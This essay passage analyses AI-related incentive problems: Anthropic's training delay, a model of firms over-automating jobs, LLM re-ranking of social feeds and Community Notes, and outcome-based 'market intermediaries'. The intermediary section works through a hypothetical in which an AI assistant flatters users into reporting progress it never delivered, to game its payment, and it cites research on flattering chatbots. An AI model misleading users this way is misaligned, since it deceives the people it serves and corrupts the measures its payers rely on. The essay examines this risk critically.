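Anthropic's next step did slow it down. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

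Investors didn't appear to expect the delay to lose Anthropic the race. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although it had been on the stock market for only eleven days and other news may have moved the price.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he has a stake in the claim. The mechanism is plausible, though, because if caution attracts good staff, a company loses less by being careful. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading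 company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

These events are closer to Armstrong and his co-authors' model, where teams take some precautions and leaders take more, than to a race in which nobody ever holds back. But the model has a single race that ends in success or disaster, so its teams never get a warning like the attack on Hugging Face. Its teams also gain nothing from safety except a lower risk of disaster, while real companies have customers who want reliable products. Because of both omissions, the model underestimates the chance that companies will hold back at all, but this doesn't show that a six-week delay is long enough.

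### Laying off other firms' customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings. But the worker now has less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

In the model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. People do all the tasks at first, for a wage *w* per task. Each firm can hand a share α of its tasks to AI at a cost *c* per task, saving *s* = *w* − *c* on each. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI to the next task costs an extra *k*α, which rises as the firm automates more.

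Workers spend a share λ of their income on the firms' product. After a layoff, new jobs or benefits replace a share η of the lost wage *w*. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*. Because the *N* firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/*N* in sales.

A firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task just covers the cost of fitting AI to it plus the firm's own share of the lost sales. That happens at α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If the firms could decide together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

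Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task and *k* is 1. Workers spend half their income on the product (λ = 0.5), and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their wages (η = 0.30). Automating a task then saves a firm *s* = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, but reduces spending on the product by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.35. Each firm bears a seventh of that loss, or 0.05, so it automates 0.70 − 0.05, or 65% of its tasks. The best level for the seven firms together is 0.70 − 0.35, or 35%.

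If the wage is $1,000 per task, these formulas give the following changes in one firm's profit per task, compared with no automation anywhere.

| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | +$61 | −$29 |
| **Firm automates 65%** | +$106 | +$16 |

Each firm earns $45 more by automating 65% instead of 35%, whatever its rivals do. All seven therefore automate 65%, and each gains $16 instead of the $61 it would have gained if all had stayed at 35%. Workers' income, including what they get from new jobs and benefits, falls from $755 per task at the 35% level to $545. Workers would do better still with no automation, so 35% is the best level only for the owners.

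Unlike the teams in the safety race, the firms here have a dominant strategy. In that race, a team's best choice depended on how careful it expected its rival to be, so one team's believable restraint could make the other more careful. Here, a firm that holds back at 35% loses $45 per task and gives $15 to each of the other six, but their choices don't change.

More competition makes the problem worse. With the same numbers, a monopoly would automate 35% of its tasks, each of two firms 52.5%, and each firm in a very large group nearly 70%. More productive AI also widens the gap. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm has a further reason to automate because it hopes to take sales from its rivals, but when all of them automate, none gains market share.

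### Why the kind of tax matters

A tax on each automated task can close the gap. The right rate is the part of the lost sales that falls on a firm's rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 in the example. Each firm then stops automating at 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35, the 35% that suits them all. This is a Pigouvian tax, but unusually, the taxed firms end up better off if the government returns the revenue to them in equal shares.

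A universal basic income, meaning an equal payment to everyone, would not change the firms' choice in this model. It would raise every firm's sales by letting people spend more. If this added $50 per task to profits, every figure in the table would rise by $50, and automating 65% would still pay $45 more than automating 35%. A tax on profits would not change the choice either. At a rate of 20%, the firm would still keep $36 of the extra $45.

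Neither result makes these policies useless. A basic income would still protect people who lose their jobs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend it as an addition to the automation tax. Payments that go only to laid-off workers, or training that gets them good jobs, do narrow the gap because they raise η. Sharing profits with workers also helps, but firms would still automate 61% of their tasks even if workers received all the profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also reject private bargaining, arguing that no voluntary agreement among the firms would hold.

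The tax would be hard to collect. In the model, each automated task replaces exactly one worker, but real software often does parts of many people's jobs. A new company that never hired anyone also has no layoffs to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a tax authority could use payroll and purchasing records. They also warn that a country acting alone might drive the automation abroad.

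### How much depends on the assumptions

The 30% replacement rate is an illustration, not an estimate, and the results depend heavily on it. The next table changes only that rate.

| Share of lost wages replaced (η) | Firms automate | Best for the firms together | Correct tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% | 35% | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 69% | 60% | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 70% | 70% | none |
| 1.20 | 71% | 80% | subsidy of 0.09 |

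The amount the firms automate hardly changes, but the best level more than doubles. When η is above 1, laid-off workers end up in better-paid jobs and spend more. Each firm then gets only a seventh of the benefit it creates, so it automates too little.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1, because workers laid off in earlier waves suffered large, lasting income losses. That is a good reason to doubt the bottom row, but it doesn't establish the top one. They also argue that even a badly aimed tax would help, but this holds only if the government gets the direction right. If it charged 0.30 when η was 1.20, firms would automate 41% of their tasks when 80% would be best, a much larger error than with no tax.

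In the model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the product, so money that moves from wages to profits leaves the market. If they spent half their profits there, firms would automate 61% of their tasks instead of 65%, which still leaves most of the gap. It is harder to say what the model's market represents. Few workers spend half their income on one industry's products, so the example makes more sense as a picture of a whole economy. But the model leaves out two features of a whole economy: the money that firms pay for AI also becomes someone's income, and a central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single market understates the problem, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere.

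Cheaper goods offset some of the harm. Each firm's output is fixed in the basic model, so lower demand reduces the price. Going from 35% to 65% automation cuts the price by $105 per unit, and buyers get the same quantity of goods as before. The paper's totals of profits and wages leave this gain out. Subtracting it from the $45 that owners lose and the $210 that workers lose leaves a net loss of $150 per task. The trap therefore remains, as it would at any η below 1, because prices fall only by the part of the lost wages that workers would have spent on the product. The loss shrinks as η rises, to about $12 per task when η is 0.80.

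The assumption that all firms are the same size matters less. A firm with half the market would bear half of the lost sales, so it would hold back more than a firm with a seventh of the market, while its small competitors would hold back less.

There is no good evidence yet that any industry has fallen into the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, and more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in over half of the cases. Ordinary cost-cutting would explain these layoffs just as well. The distinctive sign of the trap would be falling profits in the industries that lay off the most people, especially those with many small firms, such as customer support. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this would require more workers to be displaced than had been when they wrote,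 and they describe the trap as a weakness in the economy, not a current crisis.

Liability and reputation restrain AI laboratories to some extent, but they would do less to prevent layoffs. The victims of an AI accident can sue the company that caused it, but a shop can't sue a nearby firm for laying off workers who used to be its customers. Reputation helps only where customers care who does the work. Few people would pay extra for an invoice typed by a person, but some will pay extra to speak to a human being, and a firm that serves them has a reason to keep its staff even if its rivals don't.

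## Can AI re-rank feeds for something better than engagement?

What a social media feed rewards is one of the easier incentives to correct, because the company can change it in its own software, whereas an automation tax needs a legislature. The difficulty used to be measuring anything better than clicks, since judging whether a post was hostile or useful took a human reader. Milli and colleagues relied on participants to rate every tweet by hand, which few people would do every day. A large language model can score a screenful of posts in a few seconds.

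### From clicks to a hostility score

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, re-ranked feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts in their main feed and sent them to the researchers' server, which picked out the political ones. A language model then checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. If a post showed at least four signs, the server moved it far down the feed, where participants could still find it if they scrolled far enough.

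The table applies this method to four invented posts. The last column uses a different score, the approval of whichever political side likes the post less.

| Post | Chance of a click | Hostile signs | Approval, left / right | Order by clicks | Order with hostile posts moved down | Order by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Their voters are traitors and should lose the vote" | 12% | 5 | 60% / 5% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
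| Video of a dog on a skateboard | 10% | not political | 70% / 70% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "The governor's school plan is a disgrace" | 8% | 1 | 65% / 15% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Guide to what the school plan changes | 4% | 0 | 55% / 50% | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Moving hostile posts down leaves the attack on the school plan near the top, because harsh criticism is only one of the eight signs. Ranking by agreement puts the attack below the guide, whether or not the plan really is a disgrace.

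### Small changes in political feeling

Piccardi and his colleagues tested their extension on 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and the journal Science published the study in November 2025. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved down. In a parallel experiment, others spent the week with hostile posts added. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

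Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down made them 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and adding hostile posts in a second experiment made them 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, but the opposite result in the second experiment makes it more believable. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference was gone by the survey after the experiment.

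A week is short, and the campaign was unusually heated. People who use X in a browser and agree to install an extension may also not resemble other users, according to Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025).

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger and longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five ranking methods, three chosen from a competition and two of their own, on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The 9,386 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds. The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much people prefer their own party's supporters to the other's.

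| Method | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
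| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five methods, polarisation fell by a tiny 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier study, but the 2.1 measured only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 came from people cooling towards their own.

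The experiment found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents or knowledge of the news. All five estimates for polarisation were in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be, because all five methods share one control group. The two methods that only promoted agreeable posts, Uprank Bridging and Diverse Approval, had no significant effect. The differences between methods are too small to rank them, but so far the evidence for demoting hostility is a little better than for promoting agreement.

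Six months was probably long enough for any novelty to wear off. One-off treatments, such as watching a video, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average. Those effects fade, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, while a platform can leave a ranking method on indefinitely. The study didn't test whether the change lasts after the new ranking is turned off.

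The team expects the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these methods. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it gave writers no reason to change what they posted. Some evidence suggests that people write less toxic posts when they see fewer of them. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week experiment with 742 people that hid rude and abusive posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

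### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Ranking by agreement, as in the last column of the first table, is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours content that wins approval from people with opposing views. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone if its score is high enough.

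At first X used something close to a majority vote and showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. Under that rule, if 90 left-leaning raters marked a note that flatters the left as helpful and 10 right-leaning raters didn't, the note would get 90% and appear.

In February 2022 X replaced the vote with a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

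A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The software estimates raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without labels for who is on the left or right. X shows a note only if its estimated helpfulness is at least 0.40.

In a simplified example, the baseline and leniency add up to 0.5, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1. The partisan note fits a viewpoint of +0.5 and a helpfulness of 0, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. Its approval comes entirely from shared politics, so it stays hidden. Another note that averages 0.95 on both sides has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.45, so it appears.

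Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after this change. Raters split less cleanly into two camps, and a score measuring this split fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators rated a sample of the later notes as more helpful, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Other things on the platform changed during the same months, so the new model may not have caused all of these differences.

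*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, a study of 237,180 posts, estimates that a displayed note cuts further reposts by 61%. But Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note end up with a displayed one, and that the note appears an average of 26 hours after the post. Reposts have a half-life of about six hours, so if reposting kept halving at that rate, a note that took 26 hours would appear after about 95% of reposts had already happened.

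AI can write notes faster. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and human volunteers rated them in the usual way. Faster writing shortens only part of the delay, because even an instant note has to wait for raters from both sides.

Agreement is also different from truth, and a platform has to decide which it wants to promote. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, warns that bridging may neglect claims that are plainly true or false but contentious. If one side refuses to accept a correct note about an election, the note stays hidden. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment by Jason Burton and two colleagues in which bridging helped people reach consensus, while a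 different method, which promoted posts likely to improve the group's judgement, made beliefs more accurate.

X has been more cautious about using bridging to rank posts themselves. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) described a trial in which selected volunteers rated ordinary posts to help X find those liked by people who usually disagree. X said at the time that these ratings would not affect how many people saw a post.

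### Who decides what counts as better?

Any score used to rank posts reflects someone's values. Piccardi and his colleagues took their eight signs from earlier research on threats to democracy that are meant to concern both parties. But one sign, opposition to bipartisanship, is a respectable position if you think the other party's bill is terrible. Requiring a post to show four signs before moving it down protects most ordinary arguments. The researchers also found that the re-ranking affected Democrats and Republicans similarly, which is reassuring but doesn't show that it moved down equal shares of each side's posts.

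Bridging leaves more of the judgement to users, but it favours whatever both sides already accept. In the United States in 1850, a bridging feed would have ranked most abolitionist writing low.

William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues tried to avoid judging opinions by reducing the reach of the small number of extreme users who post most. They gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, one showed the newest posts first, and the third used their new method. People with the new feed saw less outrage and toxicity than people with the engagement feed. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says his team made no top-down decision about content. But Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves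 enjoyment* (2026) describes the method as also making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Someone has to define "toxic" and "constructive", and even a method that only limited frequent posters would rest on a view about how much any one person should be heard.

Once writers know how posts are scored, they will also write to improve their scores. Someone could ask a chatbot to rewrite an insult until it showed three of the eight signs instead of five. Some of these rewrites would be welcome because they would be milder. But a writer might keep the accusation and remove only the rude words, and then the score would stop measuring what it was designed to measure.

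Bridging is harder to game when it relies on real ratings, because a writer needs approval from opponents or fake accounts with a convincing history of disagreement. Diverse Approval lacked this protection because it used a language model to predict what each party's supporters would like, and a writer could privately test drafts against a similar model.

Community Notes may already show a subtler kind of gaming. New volunteers have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. Spotting one flaw and marking a note unhelpful is quicker than checking all its sources and marking it helpful. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this could explain why ratings became harsher.

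### What a calmer feed costs the platform

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a cost. Their extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the average 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads, the loss to Facebook comes to about 65 cents per person over six weeks. That is a small amount per person, but a company that depends on advertising would be reluctant to give up a quarter of its ads.

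Moving posts down may reduce use less than hiding them does. Piccardi and colleagues' preprint found no significant change in use. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that the final version did find one, with people who had less hostile feeds spending somewhat less time on X and liking fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw. In the five-method experiment, use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that X's own ranking was poor at keeping people there, in which case X could have had both a calmer feed and more viewing time.

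Users' enjoyment doesn't settle whether a feed is better either, because a feed can be good for politics but less pleasant to use. After the election, Brady's participants enjoyed Bluesky more with the new feed than with the engagement feed. Stray and colleagues' participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those who received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

The little evidence on whether advertisers would pay more to appear beside civil posts is discouraging. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that the average price of a thousand ads on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after many advertisers complained about the content near their ads. But by 2024 the price had risen to $2.23, above its 2022 level.

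Much of the benefit is also an externality. If a calmer feed makes someone less hostile towards a neighbour, the neighbour gains but the platform earns nothing. Community Notes spread more easily than re-ranking, perhaps because it leaves most of the feed alone. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* reports that it also replaced a programme of outside fact-checkers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

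### The platform, the law or the user's own software

A platform is in the best position to re-rank a feed because it can choose from all available posts, reach people on their phones and change what writers must do to find an audience. But it also bears the cost, and some of its users may leave for a more engaging rival. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media.

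A law could remove that disadvantage by binding all the rivals at once. But if it dictated the ranking, the government would decide which political posts count as hostile, and it might include attacks on itself. The European Union's milder Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Newest-first feeds are the obvious way to comply, but they have drawbacks. George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarises an experiment in which Facebook and Instagram users switched to such feeds during the 2020 election. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content. A law could instead require platforms to let independent researchers test their rankings. The government would then not have to choose a ranking, though nothing would make platforms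 adopt the better one.

The third option is middleware, outside software that each user chooses to sit between them and a platform. Piccardi and colleagues' extension is an early example. People who disagree about what makes a good feed can each have their own, and the platform's revenue doesn't affect the choice. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building GreenEarth, free software for AI-ranked feeds on Bluesky and compatible apps. Users of these apps can already pick feeds made by outsiders.

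Middleware can do less on most other platforms. A browser extension can reorder the 30 to 50 posts the platform sends, but it can't search the rest of the site for better ones. It doesn't work inside phone apps, and the platform may try to block it. Someone must also pay for the language model, and whoever runs the server can see what each user reads.

Even good middleware would do little to reduce harm to others if few people chose it. Writers would still reach their largest audiences through the platform's own feed, and the people who most enjoy hostile posts would have the least reason to switch.

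## Could an AI intermediary pay sellers for the good they do?

A calmer feed changes what a platform shows without changing who pays for it. Another proposal would change how sellers are paid and leave the product to them. In June 2025, Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord proposed a "market intermediary" in *Market Intermediaries*, from their Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI, markets and democracies could better serve what people value. The intermediary would be an AI-run buyer that contracts for many consumers at once and pays each seller according to how much good its product did those consumers.

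Edelman and Klingefjord blame the contracts that people sign. Suppose someone wants to learn Spanish. Checking whether an app had taught her would cost more than the app, so the company sells her a monthly subscription as a proxy for learning. She has to accept the standard terms because no large company will negotiate with a customer worth $20. The contract covers her alone, even if she would learn faster with two friends. The company also controls how its product is measured, and its measurements tend to track sign-ups rather than learning.

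They think a personal AI agent wouldn't solve this, because it would still be bargaining for one $20 customer. They also reject voluntary pledges, regulation and redistribution, which they think centralise power and leave the bad incentives in place. That is too sweeping, since a Pigouvian tax changes the incentive itself. When a reader made a similar point about redistribution in the comments, the Meaning Alignment Institute replied that it mostly agreed.

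### From interview to payment

Edelman and Klingefjord explain the intermediary's five components with the example of car repair, where the garage knows far more than the driver. An assessor interviews drivers about what they want, such as a car that lasts rather than one that looks good, and later checks whether they got it. A bundler groups drivers with similar cars and needs, and looks for garages that suit them. A contract builder sets a price range. The garage receives the minimum even if the repair fails, and the maximum if all goes well. An allocation mechanism then awards each group of drivers to a garage based on the garage's bid and past results. Since the garage may wait six months to learn whether its repairs have held, a working capital fund lends it money or insures it in the meantime.

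The price range a garage bids also reveals how much it trusts its own work, which drivers could not have found out by asking. A garage that trusts its work will accept a low floor in return for a high ceiling, while one that doubts it will ask for a narrow range.

### A contract for an AI assistant

In *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman suggests that an intermediary could group together 10,000 people who use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for learning or personal growth. The intermediary would pay Anthropic more than the usual price if these users did well and less if they didn't. Anthropic could treat the deal like any other contract with a large business customer.

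The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10,000 people want an AI assistant to teach them Spanish, and each would ordinarily pay $20 a month. The intermediary offers the company a floor of $10 per user and a ceiling of $30. The exact amount depends on how many users tell the assessor that they have made real progress:

payment per user = $10 + $20 × share of users reporting progress

The company could build a pleasant assistant that praises every attempt, or a demanding one that corrects mistakes and costs more to run. It could also coach users for the interview by having the assistant tell them how far they have come. Coaching costs $1 per user and teaches no Spanish, but it convinces two-thirds of the users who have made no progress that they have improved.

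| Assistant | Monthly cost per user | Users who make progress | Users who report progress | Profit at a flat $20 | Profit under the outcome contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | $6 | 40% | 40% | $14 | $12 |
| Demanding | $9 | 70% | 70% | $11 | $15 |
| Pleasant, with coaching | $7 | 40% | 80% | $13 | $19 |
| Demanding, with coaching | $10 | 70% | 90% | $10 | $18 |

At a flat price, the pleasant assistant earns $3 more than the demanding one. If nobody coaches, the outcome contract reverses this, because the intermediary pays $24 per user for the demanding assistant and $18 for the pleasant one. With the demanding assistant, 30 more users in every hundred make progress, so each extra success costs the intermediary $20, the difference between the highest and lowest prices. The contract works like a Pigouvian tax in reverse, because the company is paid for the good it does.

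The pleasant assistant with coaching is now the most profitable choice, and the intermediary pays $26 per user for the same 40% who would have made progress anyway. Coaching also weakens the reward for teaching, because most of the people whom better teaching would have helped already report progress. Switching from the pleasant assistant to the demanding one now raises the payment by only $2 but costs an extra $3.

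Narrowing the price range wouldn't solve the problem. Better teaching is profitable only if the range is wider than $10, because 30% of the range has to cover the extra $3. Coaching the pleasant assistant's users becomes profitable when the range reaches $2.50, so in this example any contract that makes better teaching profitable also makes coaching profitable.

The intermediary needs a check that the company can't influence, such as a conversation test for a random sample of users. If the company received only the floor when caught coaching, honest teaching would be its best strategy as long as the chance of getting caught was above one in four.

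Spanish is an easy case because such tests exist. For personal growth or companionship, the assessor would have little evidence except what users say, and even honest users can be wrong. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering chatbot's answers more highly. A reader of the proposal pointed to an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2026 essay *Baumol's Sawdust* adds that people can learn to prefer a cheap substitute. Someone who has only used a $10-a-month therapy app might sincerely report that it works well, without knowing what a good therapist would have done.

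The proposal deals better with two other worries. One is that users might complain falsely to get their money back. If the 10,000 users share any savings, one false complaint saves $20 in total, or a fifth of a cent each. The other is that the company might suffer from bad luck. With a single user it would get either $10 or $30, but with 10,000 users whose chances are independent, the payment per user for the demanding assistant would nearly always fall within 20 cents of $24. But pooling can't protect the company from bad luck that hits everyone at once, such as a recession when the users are looking for jobs.

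### Why sellers seldom promise results

Some contracts already tie payment to outcomes. Airlines pay for aircraft maintenance based on whether the plane can fly when scheduled, and cloud computing companies tie fees to how much of the time their service is available. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that such contracts appear where the benefit is easy to quantify and cheap to check, and where both sides can see it about equally well. It also argues that AI can create these conditions elsewhere.

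The result of aircraft maintenance also depends mostly on the seller, an advantage that AI can't supply so easily. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Coasean Compression* (2026) uses dating as an example of this difficulty. People want a lasting relationship, but dating apps sell them access to other users. A contract that charged only for "genuine connection" would have to define and verify it. It would also make the company's income depend on the mood, timing and choices of two strangers. Expensive matchmakers do charge a fee when clients marry, but marriage is a legal event that anyone can check. The value of a pub or a party is even harder to contract for, because it depends on everyone who turns up.

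AI interviews could help people describe what they want and say whether they got it. They would help much less when the result also depends on what the buyer does. One reader of the original proposal asked how a gym can promise better health if the customer may not go.

An intermediary that ignored this would encourage companies to choose their customers. In the Spanish example, suppose the 70% success rate is an average of 90% among keen learners and 50% among casual ones, in equal numbers. A company that attracted only keen learners would receive $28 per user instead of $24 without improving its teaching. The intermediary could pay for progress beyond what it expected from each kind of learner, but it would need a good forecast for every user, and companies would look for users whose prospects it had underestimated.

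The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified a deeper problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure, paying more for the measured parts draws effort away from the others. For example, a Spanish tutor might divide ten hours between vocabulary, which a test measures, and conversation, which it doesn't. If she earns a flat fee, she can divide the time as she thinks best. If her pay depends on the test, she will spend more of it on vocabulary, and her pupils' scores may rise while their Spanish gets worse. The flat fee may therefore be the better contract, even though it doesn't specify how she should use her time. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* makes the same general point, that a contract can leave things out and still be the best one economically.

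The original proposal cites Holmström and Milgrom only to argue that monitoring must be cheap, but their result also exposes a risk in the proposal. AI could remove the problem in this example by assessing conversation as well as vocabulary. But if something important remained unmeasured, such as whether pupils still enjoy the language a year later, large payments for the measured results would draw effort away from it. Paying for measured results is therefore safe only when the measurements cover nearly everything that matters or the payments are small.

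### What happened when Medicare paid for results

Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, has tested outcome-based payment on a far larger scale than any AI pilot could. Between 2012 and 2014 it introduced three programmes that adjust hospitals' payments according to results. One penalises hospitals up to 3% of their Medicare revenue if too many patients have to return. Another takes 1% from the quarter of hospitals with the most preventable harm. The third withholds part of most hospitals' payments and returns it according to measures such as deaths, safety and patient satisfaction. Penalties came to $956 million in 2019.

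In *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs*, Waters, Burns and colleagues (2022) studied hospital records from 14 states between 2007 and 2016. They compared the trend in each outcome just before Medicare announced that the outcome would count towards payment with the trend just after the payments began. They used the same method to look for side effects on conditions outside the programmes. The table gives some of their results for deaths among Medicare patients.

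| Condition | Did a programme target it? | Change in deaths per 1,000 patients, year before announcement | Change in deaths per 1,000 patients, year after start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Yes | −5.1 | +0.6 |
| Heart failure | Yes | −2.6 | +0.5 |
| Pneumonia | Yes | −5.5 | +1.4 |
| Stroke | No | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| Heart bypass surgery | No | −2.2 | +0.2 |

Death rates had been falling, but the decline then mostly stopped. The programmes may not have caused this, because the decline also stalled for stroke, which they did not target, and among patients with other insurers. But there is no sign that the payments saved lives. Five measures of patient safety improved, five got worse and three showed no clear change.

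A comparison with exempt hospitals supports the same conclusion. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* describes a study by Figueroa and colleagues of 4,267 hospitals, 1,348 of them outside the third programme. Death rates for the three targeted conditions fell by 0.13% in the hospitals the programme covered and by 0.14% in the others. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* cites an international review that found little evidence that performance pay improves care. Some studies in that review found that such pay discouraged doctors from treating the sickest patients, the hospital equivalent of attracting only keen learners.

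Medicare also bases some of its payments on what customers report, as the AI intermediary would. Patients' survey answers have counted towards hospital payments since 2012, according to *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction*. Doctors interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* said this was one of the pressures that led to inappropriate opioid use, because hospitals feared poor scores for pain control. The hospitals may have misjudged what patients wanted. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found that satisfaction scores did not change when one institution prescribed fewer opioids after hip surgery, though only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the change, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Tying payment to customers' reports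 can change what sellers do even when they are wrong about what earns a good report.

These results cast doubt on the proposal because Medicare already has much of what an intermediary is supposed to provide. It buys for millions of people, hospitals can hardly refuse its terms, and it collects its own data. Waters and colleagues suggest that the programmes achieved so little because the rewards for reducing deaths were modest, the measures were noisy or changed too often for hospitals to respond, and some hospitals may have improved their paperwork instead of their care. AI could probably make the measures less noisy. Larger rewards would get more attention from hospitals but would also make it more profitable to improve the paperwork.

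### A pilot with no published results

Edelman and Klingefjord planned to try an intermediary on 200 people in the summer of 2025. They chose social life as the market, partly because organisers of events and outings seemed easy to recruit and participants could say how things had gone. The Meaning Alignment Institute applied for $185,000 on Manifund, a website for charitable grants. It planned to start with groups of 12 to 20 people. In the main trial, an AI system would interview the 200 participants about what was missing from their lives and spend $20,000 on activities to provide it. The researchers would then compare the results with participants' ordinary spending.

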